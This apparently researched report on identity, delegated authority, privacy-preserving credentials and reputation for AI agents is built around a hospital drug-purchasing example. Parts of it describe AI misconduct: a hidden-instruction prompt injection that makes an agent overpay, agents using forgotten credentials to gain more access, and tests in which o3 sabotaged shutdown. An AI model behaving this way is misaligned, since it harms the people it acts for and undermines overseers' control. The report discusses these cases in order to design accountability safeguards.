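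An agent ID is a unique identifier for one instance, together with its certificates and any identities bound to it. If one instance of the hospital's agent malfunctioned, a wholesaler could block that instance and keep trading with the others. IDs can also link an instance to those it creates. In their earlier paper, Chan and colleagues imagine a user who tells an instance to run a personalised influence campaign. The instance creates many others, each assigned to persuade one person. Each conversation might look harmless on its own, but an investigator could follow the linked IDs back to the original instance.

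A recipient can rely on an ID only if nobody altered it on the way, its stated author wrote it, and it belongs to the instance that presented it. Encryption and signatures deal well with the first two conditions. The third is harder to ensure, because an attacker may attach a genuine ID to a different agent. The recipient also has to trust the author, since an ID that meets all three conditions may still contain false information.

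Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments with IDs, mainly where agents handle money or contact real people. They would let services slow down agents without IDs but not block them. Criminals could use a log of an agent's activity to see which websites it visits often and plant malicious instructions there.

### Authority that shrinks as agents pass it on

An agent that delegates part of a job must also delegate some authority. The purchasing agent needs the courier's dispatch agent to collect a crate but not to buy medicines, so the dispatch agent's credential should cover only one collection from one address, for a fee of up to £60, until 7 a.m. If the dispatch agent passes the job to a driver's scheduling agent, that agent needs only the address and the time.

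Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, state that each step in a delegation chain must narrow the set of permitted actions. A verifier can enforce this if it receives the whole chain. The verifier's software starts from the hospital's grant and checks that the holder named in each credential signed the next one. It then applies the strictest version of every term, which means the lowest spending limit, the earliest expiry time, and only the products that appear on every list. If an agent three steps down wrote itself a limit of £5,000, the software would still apply the hospital's limit of £2,000.

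Narrowing each grant does not by itself limit total spending. Suppose the purchasing agent has £2,000 to spend and asks two other agents to look for hydralazine, giving each a limit of £1,500. Each grant is narrower than the original, but together the two agents could spend £3,000. If they buy from separate wholesalers, each wholesaler could check the chain correctly and still miss the overspending. Somebody therefore has to keep a running total, most obviously in the hospital's payment system.

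Long chains are also a privacy problem, because the courier could learn what the hospital is buying and on whose orders. Cryptography can hide some of those details.

### Which check would have stopped the hydroxyzine

Suppose the agent accepted the substitute at 7 p.m. and 200 vials of hydroxyzine cost £1,400. The wholesaler's software would have got these results:

| Check | Result | Stops the order? |
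|---|---|---|
| Signature | The hospital signed the credential | No |
| Expiry | 7 p.m. is before 8 a.m. the next day | No |
| Revocation | The hospital had not cancelled it | No |
| Spending limit | £1,400 is below £2,000 | No |
| Permitted product | Hydroxyzine is not hydralazine | Yes |

Only the product check would have saved the patient, and only because the hospital named a single drug in the credential. If the credential had permitted any prescription medicine, hydroxyzine would have passed the check. The software should also compare product codes rather than ask a language model whether the names match.

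A list of permitted products blocks anything not on it, so nobody has to remember to forbid substitutes. But it also blocks sensible substitutes. The agent would have to find someone at the hospital to approve one, perhaps at night, and a patient might wait longer for a drug.

A wholesaler has some reason to be lax about the check, because it loses a sale each time it refuses an order. The hospital could run the same check itself, with ordinary software that blocks the agent from signing an acceptance for any product not on the list. This would work even if the wholesaler had never heard of agent credentials.

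None of these checks covers the contents of the crate. They would all have passed if the agent had ordered hydralazine and a warehouse worker had packed hydroxyzine by mistake, or if the pharmacist had asked for the wrong drug. Credentials would still help afterwards, since the signed order would show whether the mistake happened in the warehouse or at the hospital.

### Three technical families

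Engineers already have several ways to do parts of this, and each proves something different.

OAuth lets a person give a program limited access to an account without giving it the password. The person logs in to the service and approves a request, and the service issues a token, a string of characters that the program attaches to its later requests. The token shows that someone with authority over the account permitted certain uses of that service. An ordinary token works for whoever holds it. An extension called DPoP (Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession) ties the token to a private key, so a stolen token is useless without the key. Another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, replaces a vague permission such as "may place orders" with detailed terms, which could include a product and a price.

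OAuth is much weaker outside a single service. Chan and colleagues note that an OAuth token can't link one agent's activity across different companies, or connect an agent to the sub-agents it creates. Otsuka and colleagues think OAuth handles one step of delegation well but not a chain of steps.

Workload identity is a way to identify running programs. In the SPIFFE framework (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an issuing authority checks details of a running program, such as which machine it is on and which account started it, and then gives it a short-lived certificate. Thousands of copies of the same agent can each have their own certificate. WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) extends the idea to programs that work across several systems. Otsuka and colleagues write that this kind of identity authenticates "the container and not the content", so a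 wholesaler would know which program had contacted it but not what that program was about to do.

Verifiable credentials, a format from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), are closest to paper documents. An issuer signs a statement, the holder keeps it in a digital wallet, and any verifier can check it without an account at the issuer. Holders often identify themselves with decentralised identifiers, which are names they create themselves, each leading to a document that lists the holder's public keys. *Who verifies the verifier?* (Singal, 2026) presents the case for giving agents identities and delegated authority this way, from the point of view of Indicio, a company in the business. A verifier can confirm that an issuer signed a statement, but still has to decide whether to believe the issuer.

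| Family | What a valid one proves | What it leaves open | Use in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth token | Someone with authority over an account granted certain access | Who is using the token, unless it requires a key | The agent may place orders through the hospital's account |
| Workload identity | Which running program sent a message | What the program may do, and for whom | The order came from the purchasing agent on the hospital's server |
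| Verifiable credential | An issuer made a certain statement about the holder | Whether the statement is true | A regulator has licensed the hospital to buy prescription drugs |

A careful wholesaler might want all three, since an impostor can be on a licensed hospital's network, and the hospital's own program may not be authorized to buy anything.

### The state of the standards in late 2026

Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the main standards in April and found none that covers the whole life of an agent's identity. Methods for identifying which program is acting were the most mature. Those for granting it permission worked in simple cases but not for long delegation chains.

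The US standards agency, NIST, opened its own project in February with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed to show how companies could use existing standards to tell agents from people, grant agents permissions, link them to the users they act for, log what they do and trace the data they rely on. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

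The project starts with agents inside a single organisation, where one employer controls the agents and most of the systems they use. Booth and colleagues leave outside agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. Starting inside one organisation is reasonable, but a network of agents depends on the harder case of dealing with outside agents. The wholesaler, for example, has to deal with a hospital's agent that it did not set up and cannot inspect.

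In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* warned that companies were repeating old security mistakes in their hurry to use agents, and argued that existing identity standards were the right foundation. It conceded that agents working for consumers pose a harder problem, because a shop may be unable to tell an agent from its owner. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from attackers. On 27 October, it followed with principles for agent identity systems in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

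The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is also building on existing standards. Its most relevant document is *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft that its WIMSE group has adopted. In the July version, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), whose employers include Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Okta, describe how to apply WIMSE and OAuth to agents without inventing new protocols. According to the minutes in the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), one of the editors said in June that AI is software, so nobody is starting from scratch, but that no single standard will be enough. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the draft, and the text can still change a great deal before it becomes a standard, if it ever does.

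A more basic WIMSE document specifies how a program proves its identity with a key. In July it was in its final round of comments within the group. Its editors had mostly details left to fix and aimed to finish before the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco.

There is less agreement on how agents from different companies should talk to one another. According to the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*, participants at a July session strongly supported doing the work at the IETF and forming a group for it, but did not support the organisers' proposed scope. The organisers' slides leave identity to WIMSE, permissions to the IETF's OAuth group and ways of finding agents to another proposed group. Even if every group succeeds, someone will have to make their work fit together.

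The W3C community group that works on credentials is at an earlier stage. W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026) records that the group heard a presentation in April on a framework for agent identity, delegation and accountability. The group also banned bots from its mailing list at the same meeting.

### How many agents identify themselves

Nobody appears to have published an independent count. Otsuka and colleagues repeat survey figures in which 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared keys. These are shares of organisations, so they are a poor guide to the share of agents, since one company may run ten agents and another ten thousand. The same report cites an analysis of company systems that found 144 non-human identities for every human one, but that figure includes ordinary programs and automated services, many of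 them unrelated to AI.

Governments may also know little about their own agents. In August the US intelligence official Doug Cossa said that federal agencies had no unified system for establishing an AI agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

### Borrowed passwords, old keys and tired approvers

The simplest way to let an agent use an account is to give it the owner's password, and NIST found this already common at work and at home. If the pharmacist did so, the wholesaler's log would record that the pharmacist accepted the hydroxyzine, with no sign that an agent was involved, and the pharmacist could not easily prove that an agent did it. Account owners might be blamed for something an agent did, or might falsely blame an agent for something they did themselves. The same problem arises when someone runs an agent on their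 own computer under their own user account.

Many developers give agents long-lived keys instead, because that is the quickest way to get a prototype working. Such a key often gives access to everything a service offers, and anyone who finds it can use it. Developers tend to leave these keys unprotected in settings files and logs. An agent that uses the same key across many tools gives thieves many chances to copy it, and the log will show that someone used the key but not who.

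Modern tokens don't solve this if companies give them broad permissions. An agent with a general instruction may try many routes to its goal, including ones its owner never considered. NIST warns that it may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access, so the company has to remove old credentials from its systems as well as tightly limit the agent's own token.

Asking a person to approve each step is a weak safeguard because people stop reading the requests. If an agent asks 120 times a day and a careful answer takes one minute, its owner would spend two hours a day on approvals. Attackers already exploit this by sending login prompts to someone's phone until the person gives in and taps "allow". A request approved without being read still goes into the log as a human decision, which may later make the person who approved it look responsible.

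A rule that a pharmacist must approve every substitute would work well for the hospital if requests were rare. But if the agent also asked about gloves, bandages and delivery times, the pharmacist might approve the hydroxyzine along with everything else. One remedy NIST mentions is to have a person approve a whole plan at the start. The agent would then need to ask again only before departing from the plan, such as by changing a drug.

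### A known agent can still behave badly

A credential can establish what an agent is and what it is permitted to do, but even a flawless one can't guarantee that the agent will behave well. Otsuka and colleagues observe that the same model can respond differently to the same input. The agent's operator might also put a different model behind the same key.

Permission can also become outdated during a task. A commenter on the NIST post described an agent that is authorised at the start of a task, then changes tools, hands work to another agent or finds a different route to the goal. Every identity and permission along the way might be valid even though the agent is no longer doing what its owner intended. Asking the owner to approve each change would bring back the problem of tired approvers.

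An attacker can exploit the gap. Suppose a supplier hides instructions on its website for visiting agents to pay double for hydralazine. The purchasing agent follows them and orders 200 vials for £1,900. The order goes through because the drug is on the permitted list, the price is within the limit and the hospital's signature is genuine. The hospital will probably have to pay first and dispute the price afterwards, since the supplier can show that an authorised agent agreed to it. But no hidden instruction could have made the agent spend more than £2,000 or buy anything except hydralazine.

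## Proving what matters without revealing the rest

A record complete enough to show who was at fault also reveals what people wanted and did. Investigators of the wrong delivery would want the pharmacist's original request, the agent's instructions and every message it exchanged. A wholesaler who saw the same file would learn how badly the hospital needed the drug and how much it was willing to pay.

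Private individuals have more to lose. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, points out that an agent's dealings may reveal a person's goals, constraints and the decisions they are willing to delegate. Web tracking can already show that somebody visited several airlines' sites, but an agent's instructions might show that they needed a flight that suited a medical condition, cost less than a certain sum and got them to a job interview without their employer finding out.

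Flanagan accepts that identifying agents helps settle who is liable when something goes wrong. But a service can often check an agent's authority without learning who granted it. She worries most that the information agents exchange to win trust will let separate services link one person's activities. Otsuka and colleagues, by contrast, stress that a grant of authority should be traceable to a principal with legal standing. Both aims can be partly met if very few people can trace the grant, and only for good reason.

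### Salted hashes

Selective disclosure means proving some facts in a credential while keeping the others hidden. The IETF published a standard for it, SD-JWT, in November 2025. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025) sets out the method in full. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short string called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the text.

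Here is how it could work for three attributes of the hospital's purchasing agent. The strings are invented and shortened.

| Attribute | Value | Salt | Hash in the signed credential | Shown to the wholesaler? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted product | Hydralazine | m4Qz… | 9fK2… | Yes |
| Spending limit | £2,000 | t8Lw… | Xe71… | No |
| Requested by | Staff number 4471 | c0Rv… | 3bPd… | No |

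The hospital's system picks a new random string, called a salt, for each attribute. It hashes each salt together with the attribute's name and value, puts the three hashes into the credential in shuffled order, and signs the credential. The issuer, the expiry time and the agent's public key stay in plain text. The agent receives the signed credential and, separately, the salts, names and values.

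To place the order, the agent sends the wholesaler the credential, along with the salt, name and value for the permitted product. The wholesaler's software checks the hospital's signature, hashes the salt, name and value together, and looks for the result among the signed hashes. If the agent had changed "hydralazine" to "hydroxyzine", the hash would not match. When the agent signs the wholesaler's random number to prove that the credential is its own, it can also sign a hash of everything it sent, so that nobody can remove an attribute in transit.

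The salts prevent guessing. There are only 10,000 four-digit staff numbers, so without a salt a laptop could hash them all in a moment and see which one matched. Fett and colleagues recommend at least 128 random bits per salt, which gives about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible salts to try with each staff number.

A hidden attribute can still serve as evidence later. A court could order the hospital to reveal the staff number and its salt, then compare them with the credential that the wholesaler received. The hospital could not substitute another number, because its hash would not match the one in the credential. This works only if somebody has kept the salt.

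An agent that could hide its credential's expiry time could use an expired credential, so Fett and colleagues forbid issuers to let agents hide anything critical to a credential's validity. A wholesaler also needs to see the agent's spending limit to refuse orders that exceed it, but seeing the limit tells the wholesaler how much to charge. With salted hashes, the hospital has to reveal the limit, accept that the wholesaler can't check it, or enforce it in its own payment system.

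Credentials can also leak information about what they hide. In *Compact and Selective Disclosure for Verifiable Credentials*, Buldini, Mazzocca and colleagues (2025) point out that a verifier can count the hashes. If the hospital added a fourth attribute only for controlled drugs, four hashes would reveal that the credential includes it. Issuers can add meaningless decoy hashes or use the alternative Buldini and colleagues built, which compresses all the attributes into one value of fixed size. It reduced the data sent by 93% when the holder revealed one attribute out of 100.

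The issuer's name may also reveal something about the holder. Fett and colleagues give the example of a vaccination credential from a drug rehabilitation centre. A cancelled credential can expose its holder too. *A Risk Assessment Framework for Digital Identification Systems* (2025) notes that a revoked driving licence may suggest a drink-driving offence.

The conflict between privacy and accountability appears in the standard. Fett and colleagues advise verifiers not to store credentials after checking them, because signed personal data is especially valuable to thieves, who can prove that it is genuine. The standard allows exceptions for needs such as legal audits, if the storage is secure and somebody has assessed the effect on privacy. A wholesaler that expects disputes over medicines would have a good case for an exception, as would many other businesses that use agents.

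### Proofs that nobody can link

An SD-JWT credential carries the same signature and hashes every time the agent shows it. If the agent reveals the product to one wholesaler and the spending limit to another, the two wholesalers can compare copies and learn both. The hospital can prevent this by issuing a batch of credentials, one for each use, with different salts and keys. But the hospital would still recognise any credential that a wholesaler passed back to it. A government issuer may be able to make verifiers report what they see. Fett and colleagues concede that no method based on salted hashes can prevent this kind of tracking.

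Zero-knowledge proofs convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The cryptographer Claus Schnorr devised a classic example, which works even with tiny numbers. Suppose an agent's secret is 7, and it has published 13, the remainder after dividing 2⁷ by 23.

1. The agent picks a random number, 4, and sends 16, the remainder after dividing 2⁴ by 23.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge, 3.
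3. The agent works out 4 + 3 × 7 = 25 and sends 3, the remainder after dividing by 11. (Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps in this arithmetic.)
4. The verifier checks that 2³ and 16 × 13³ leave the same remainder after division by 23. Both leave 8.

An impostor could prepare for only one of the 11 possible challenges. Real systems use numbers so large that a lucky guess is practically impossible. The verifier learns nothing about the 7, because anyone could fake a record of such an exchange by choosing the challenge and the answer first and then working out an opening number to fit.

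BBS signatures, named after the cryptographers Dan Boneh, Xavier Boyen and Hovav Shacham, apply this idea to credentials. *The BBS Signature Scheme* (2024), a draft specification, describes how an issuer signs many attributes with a single short signature. The holder then sends a proof that it has a valid signature covering the attributes it reveals, without showing the signature itself. Each proof uses new random numbers, so two proofs from the same signature look unrelated even to the issuer, and wholesalers could not link them by comparing copies.

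Zero-knowledge proofs can also solve the spending limit problem. A BBS proof on its own can only reveal or hide a whole attribute, but the agent could add a second proof that the hidden limit is at least £1,400, the price of the order. The wholesaler would learn that the order was within the limit and nothing more about what the hospital could pay.

The technology is fast enough for ordinary use. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) describes a scheme called Longfellow that produces a proof from an existing identity document in under a second on a phone, without the issuer having to change anything. But in late October the feature was still switched off in the European Union's model digital wallet, which member states can use as a pattern for their own.

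Complete unlinkability is sometimes unwelcome. A wholesaler could not tell whether ten orders came from one buyer or ten, and no buyer could build a reputation. *BBS per Verifier Linkability* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2026) is a draft extension for services that need to recognise a returning holder.

### When harmless facts identify someone

No proof can protect facts that the holder chooses to reveal. An agent might tell one service that its user lives in a town of 50,000 people and has a job held by one person in 500, which describes 100 people. It might tell another service that its user lives in the same town and has a medical condition found in one person in 100, which describes 500 people. If the services share this information, and the job and the condition are independent, the expected number of people who match both descriptions is 50,000 × 1/500 × 1/100 = 1.

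This is not quite enough to identify the user, since somebody else in the town may match by chance. The probability that nobody else does is about 37%, and it rises to 92% if the agent also reveals the user's birth month, which one person in 12 shares. These figures assume that the job and the condition are independent. If the job tends to cause the condition, so that one worker in ten has it, about ten people would match.

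Unlinkable proofs make it harder to connect the two disclosures, but other clues may still connect them. Porcelli notes that sites can link visits by network address, and an agent might well contact both services from the same address within a second. Agents also make many more disclosures than people do by hand. A user's software could keep a list of what it has revealed and to whom, and ask the user before revealing another fact if the combination would match too few people.

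### Opening a hidden identity

Trading partners often don't need a principal's name unless something goes wrong. An intermediary could hold the name and release it if a court orders it to, as Chan and colleagues suggested. But a single intermediary could read the names it holds at any time, or have them all stolen.

Cryptographers have worked on this problem since at least 1991, when David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced group signatures. Any member can sign for the group, and outsiders can check that a member signed but not which one. A manager holds a key that can reveal the signer. Identity escrow is similar. The agent attaches its principal's name in encrypted form, with a zero-knowledge proof that the name matches the one in its credential.

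To stop anyone from opening names alone, several keepers can share the key. Adi Shamir published a simple way to do this in 1979. If the key is 7, it can be hidden in the line y = 7 + 5x, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. Three keepers each get one height of the line, 12 at x = 1, 17 at x = 2 or 22 at x = 3. Any two keepers can redraw the line and find the 7. One keeper alone can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. In modern versions, each keeper does part of the decryption, so the whole key never exists in one place.

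The rules for using the key matter as much as the mathematics. Suppose someone's agent sells fake blood-pressure tablets on an anonymous marketplace and a buyer falls ill. A court, a medicines regulator and a privacy watchdog each hold a share of the key. The buyer, an insurer or the police could ask them to reveal the seller's identity, but only with a signed record of the sale. The marketplace could not ask just to get a list of its customers. The court would decide whether the claim was serious enough. The other two would check for themselves that the request was genuine and covered only that sale, because they would add no protection if they approved whatever the court sent them.

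Requiring more keepers to agree prevents more abuse but also blocks more proper requests. The table assumes that each keeper wrongly approves 5% of improper requests and wrongly refuses 10% of proper ones, and that their mistakes are independent.

| Keepers who must agree | Improper requests that succeed | Proper requests that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 14.3% | 0.1% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 2.8% |
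| All three | 0.01% | 27.1% |

Requiring two of the three keepers is a sensible compromise with these numbers, but a government that could give orders to all three would in effect hold the key alone.

Two keepers could decrypt a name in secret, because decryption leaves no mark on the encrypted copy. Storing their shares in hardware that records each use in a public log would make this harder. Rules could also require keepers to tell the person concerned after a fixed delay, and to publish how many requests they received and granted. Auditors might test keepers by sending them improper requests.

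Refusals need a record too, since a keeper might stall to protect a friend. A rule could give each keeper 14 days to answer in writing, count silence as a refusal, and let the buyer appeal. Even then, the name the buyer gets might belong to someone who had rented out their credential, but the buyer would at least have a person to question.

### Personhood credentials

Services can punish some misconduct without learning the offender's name. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential that proves only that its holder is a real person. Each issuer gives a person at most one. The holder has a different pseudonym at each service, and services cannot link the pseudonyms even with the issuer's help. A forum could therefore allow one account per credential and stop a banned user from returning under another name. This limits Sybil attacks, in which one party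 gains influence by posing as many people.

People could also use the credential to vouch for their AI agents. A marketplace would know that a real person had vouched for an agent, and could suspend that person's right to vouch if the agent cheated. But Adler and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that suing over an agent's conduct requires an identifiable principal, which the credential alone does not provide. So the buyer of the fake tablets could get the seller banned but could not claim compensation, unless the credential also came with a name in escrow.

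Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single institution controls who can take part online. A hostile government might otherwise deny credentials to dissidents. But having more issuers weakens the limit on accounts. By Porcelli's formula, one person can appear on a site as several different visitors, up to the sum of the limits set by all the issuers the site accepts. If five issuers each allow one, a person can appear as up to five. In a user study, *Personhood Credentials* (2025), some participants wanted one issuer, such as the government, and others wanted several that could catch one another misusing data.

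Using the credential may not stay voluntary. Adler and colleagues expect people to suspect that an agent without one has something to hide, which would put pressure on others to get one. About 850 million people have no official identity document and could be shut out if issuers rely on such documents. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) points out other problems with biometrics: not everyone has an iris to scan, people cannot change their biometric data, and consent means little without a real way to opt out.

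Porcelli still describes personhood credentials as a concept without a deployment. The closest large system is run by World, an iris-scanning company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman. In March 2026 World released AgentKit, which lets verified people delegate their proof of humanity to AI agents (Snow, 2026, *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*). World reported nearly 18 million verified people at the time, about 0.2% of the world's population (The Defiant, *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*). In April it announced new or expanded links with companies including Zoom, Tinder and Shopify, but Axios noted that it had struggled to persuade everyday internet users to sign up (*Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services*, 2026).

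Porcelli would instead rely on state identity documents, through the digital wallets that EU countries must offer by the end of 2026. A person shows the wallet to one issuer and receives a limited number of tokens, which the issuer signs without being able to see them. Spending a token at a website proves that a person vouches for the visitor. The state might learn who obtained tokens, but not where they spent them.

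This plan also has gaps. Today's wallets let a person create several pseudonyms with the same issuer and collect a full set of tokens for each. People could also sell their tokens, much as users of Idena, an earlier system, rented out their keys. A website cannot tell a sold token from one that a person has lent to their own agent, so the limit on tokens caps how many each person can sell but does not prevent sales.

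### Who can look under each design

The operator of a central system can read every request, message and result, because they all pass through its own machines. Selective disclosure between its agents would therefore hide nothing from the operator. Users might hide their names with anonymous credentials, but a request as detailed as the one in Flanagan's flight example could still identify them. Investigators would have an unusually complete record, but only if the operator let them see it. Outside keepers could share the key to the stored logs, which would protect old records but not what the operator saw while its agents were working.

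In a network, no party starts with the complete record, so the hospital, the wholesaler and the courier have to agree on what each will show, in which format, and who they trust to hold the hidden names. A weaker party may have little choice about what it shows. For example, a wholesaler that dominated the market could insist on seeing every buyer's spending limit.

Decentralised records can also expose people more than a private database would. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that an agent is running its registered code and that its registered user is operating it, without revealing its private settings. But the system records which agents belong to each user's account on a public blockchain. The account need not carry a name, but anyone who traced one agent to its user could identify all the other agents on that account, and the user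 could not erase the record.

A network is also less private than it appears if its agents run on hosted models. The hospital's agent may hide its spending limit from the wholesaler, but if the limit is in its instructions, the model's developer receives it along with the pharmacist's request. If the wholesaler's agent used the same developer's model, one company could read both sides of the negotiation. The courier avoids this by running an open-weight model on its own servers.

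## Keeping one identity when software can be copied and changed

A marketplace that bans a pseudonym, or a court that uncovers a hidden name, achieves little if nobody can recognise the offending agent when it returns. People are usually easy to recognise because each has one body, but an operator can copy an agent in seconds, give it a different model, erase its memory or combine it with another agent. After each change, someone has to decide whether the old agent's record and permissions still apply.

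### What could count as the same agent

Suppose the hospital has used one purchasing agent for a year. It copies the agent for a second site, moves both copies to a newer model and wipes one copy's memory after a privacy complaint. The hospital then merges with a neighbouring hospital and combines their agents into one. The number of agents involved depends on what counts as a single agent.

| What one counts | After copying | After a model update | After a memory wipe | After combining two agents |
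|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Same | Different | Same | Same only if both used one model |
| Instance | Each copy is a new one | Usually new, since the software restarts | Same program, without its history | New |
| Cryptographic key | Same if the operator copies the key too | Same | Same | Whichever key the operator keeps |
| Memory and goals | Same at first, then diverging | Same if they survive the change | Memory gone, goals perhaps intact | A mixture |
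| Legal owner | Same | Same | Same | The merged hospital |

Each of these is the right thing to count for some purpose. If a model tends to confuse hydralazine with hydroxyzine, blocking one instance leaves every other customer's agent free to make the same mistake, so the block has to apply to the weights. If an attacker has hijacked one instance, blocking that instance is enough, and blocking the model would cut off thousands of innocent customers. A patient who wants compensation needs to identify the owner.

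The key is the easiest of the five to check but reveals the least, because an operator can use it with any software. Memory and goals come closest to what people mean by "the same person", but nobody can inspect an agent's goals directly.

A useful record would therefore list the owner, key, model version and instance separately, with the date of each change. A wholesaler could then see that an agent with 5,000 good orders had made only 12 of them with its current model.

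### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. Thin identity ties an AI's action to a human principal, which signed credentials and delegation chains are meant to do. Thick identity identifies the AI agent itself as a lasting unit with stable, coherent goals.

Arbel and colleagues argue that thin identity is not enough, using the example of a Walmart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. If the law could punish only Walmart, the company might screen and supervise its staff better, but it often could not have known what the employee was planning. The employee did know, and could have chosen not to do it. An AI agent's owner may likewise choose and instruct it with care and still not foresee what it will do, and checking every decision would cost more than the agent saves. They therefore want the law to be able to penalise the AI itself, such as by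 taking away money or computing power that it needs for its goals. This assumes that the AI takes penalties into account when it plans, but not that it is conscious.

Such a penalty has to fall on whatever has the goals. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and a public that always blames Anna. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If instead the twins are happy as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and transfer her savings to Betty before a court can seize them. The law can deter the first pair only by treating them as two agents and punishing the guilty one, whereas it must treat the second pair as one agent and punish both.

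Copies of an AI could be like either pair. If a thousand instances share one goal and don't mind which of them achieves it, they can let one take the blame and move its resources to the others. If each instance cares only about its own task, a penalty on one doesn't matter to the rest.

There is little evidence about which is closer to the truth. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend their self-interest to their copies. The evidence is weak because the added sentence also made the situation more dramatic, and small changes of wording can alter a model's behaviour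 for many reasons.

Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, partly because some models act to avoid being shut down. Arbel and colleagues point out that this can reassure a model only if the preserved weights share the goals of whatever is resisting shutdown. If those goals belong to one conversation, with its own instructions and memory, keeping the weights does not preserve the goals.

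Even with good evidence about copies, deciding what counts as one agent would be hard. Agents built on several companies' models may work as one group, and some agents exist for only a few minutes. An operator can copy an agent's weights alone, or its instructions and conversations too. Two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals. Arbel and colleagues hope to avoid settling these questions in advance by letting AI-run companies sort themselves into units with common goals.

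Their argument is strongest for agents that run for months and manage money. Many agents today finish one task and stop. Unless such an agent has goals that outlast the task, penalising it in practice penalises its owner, and thin identity is enough for that.

### What a good name is worth

A lasting identity encourages good conduct because it gives an agent future business to lose. Suppose a wholesaler's sales agent earns 10 in each round of honest trading, or 60 once if it cheats, and each round's income counts 0.9 times as much as the previous round's. Honest trading is then worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 and so on, which adds up to 10/(1 − 0.9), or 100. If every buyer recognises a cheat and refuses to deal with it again, cheating is worth only 60, so the agent does better by trading honestly.

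Buyers don't have to catch every cheat. If they catch a share d of cheats, an agent that cheats once and then trades honestly can expect 60 + 0.9 × (1 − d) × 100, which is less than 100 when d is above 56%.

The agent also needs a long enough future. One reason to discount later income is that the operator may retire the agent. If the chance of this is 10% after each round, the agent lasts ten rounds on average. If it lasted less than six rounds on average, cheating would be profitable even if buyers caught every cheat. An instance that exists for one purchase has no future sales to lose, so its reputation has to belong to something that lasts longer, such as its operator.

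If a cheat can come back under a new name for free, it can take 60 every round, which is worth 600. Cheating gains it an extra 60 − 10 = 50 now, and it pays for the new name one round later, when costs count only 0.9 as much. To cancel that gain and deter cheating, a new name must cost at least 50/0.9, or about 55.6.

The operator can also cheat by running a second copy under the same name for a single round. If each copy cheats a different buyer, together they take 120 and lose a name worth 100. Buyers would need to limit how much business one name can do at once, or insist that only one copy uses it at a time.

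### Honest newcomers pay too

Nobody can tell an honest newcomer from a cheat with a new name, so both have to pay the 55.6 fee. An honest agent that stays permanently keeps only 44.4 of its 100, and one that leaves before its eighth round makes a loss. A small clinic's agent that expected three rounds of trade, worth 27.1, would not join. Instead of charging a fee, the market could make newcomers trade for eight rounds without profit, which would deter cheats just as well but put the same burden on honest newcomers.

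Friedman and Resnick (2001) showed in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that this burden is hard to avoid. In their model, players meet in random pairs. Two who cooperate get 1 each, and two who cheat get nothing. A player who cheats a cooperative partner gets 2, and the partner loses 1. Everyone can see the full history of every name, and some players leave each round while others join.

If names are permanent, players can trust newcomers and punish only those who cheated in the previous round. If players can easily get new names, a cheat can avoid punishment by returning as a newcomer. Players could deter cheating by agreeing to stop cooperating forever after a single offence, but then one malicious player or one accidental mistake would end cooperation for everybody. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large group with occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement achieves much more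 cooperation than one in which newcomers accept poor treatment at first.

They also describe how this happened in online support groups. One woman invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy. After the group found her out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and then to others. In another case, a supposed 15-year-old deceived about 400 parents of premature babies. The group began to check that its members really were parents of premature babies, and the suspicion put off some genuine newcomers.

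A fee passes to someone else, whereas a slow registration process only wastes time. But the fee keeps out people who would gain little from joining, even when admitting them costs nothing. Friedman and Resnick prefer a free pseudonym that each person can obtain only once for each group of related sites. The unlinkable personhood credentials proposed later closely resemble this.

For AI agents, such a pseudonym would have to belong to the owner, because an owner can create any number of agents. It would also be less of a deterrent if pseudonyms could be rented cheaply. If someone will rent theirs out for 20, a banned cheat can return for that price, far below the 55.6 needed to deter cheating.

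### One party behind many names

When new names are easy to get, one party can also pose as many participants at once. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur named this tactic and examined whether computers that know nothing about one another could prevent it without a trusted authority.

One way to check that participants are distinct is to give each a test that uses a lot of computing power. But an attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as 50 participants. If the tests take place at different times, the attacker can create any number of identities, because the same machines can pass one test after another.

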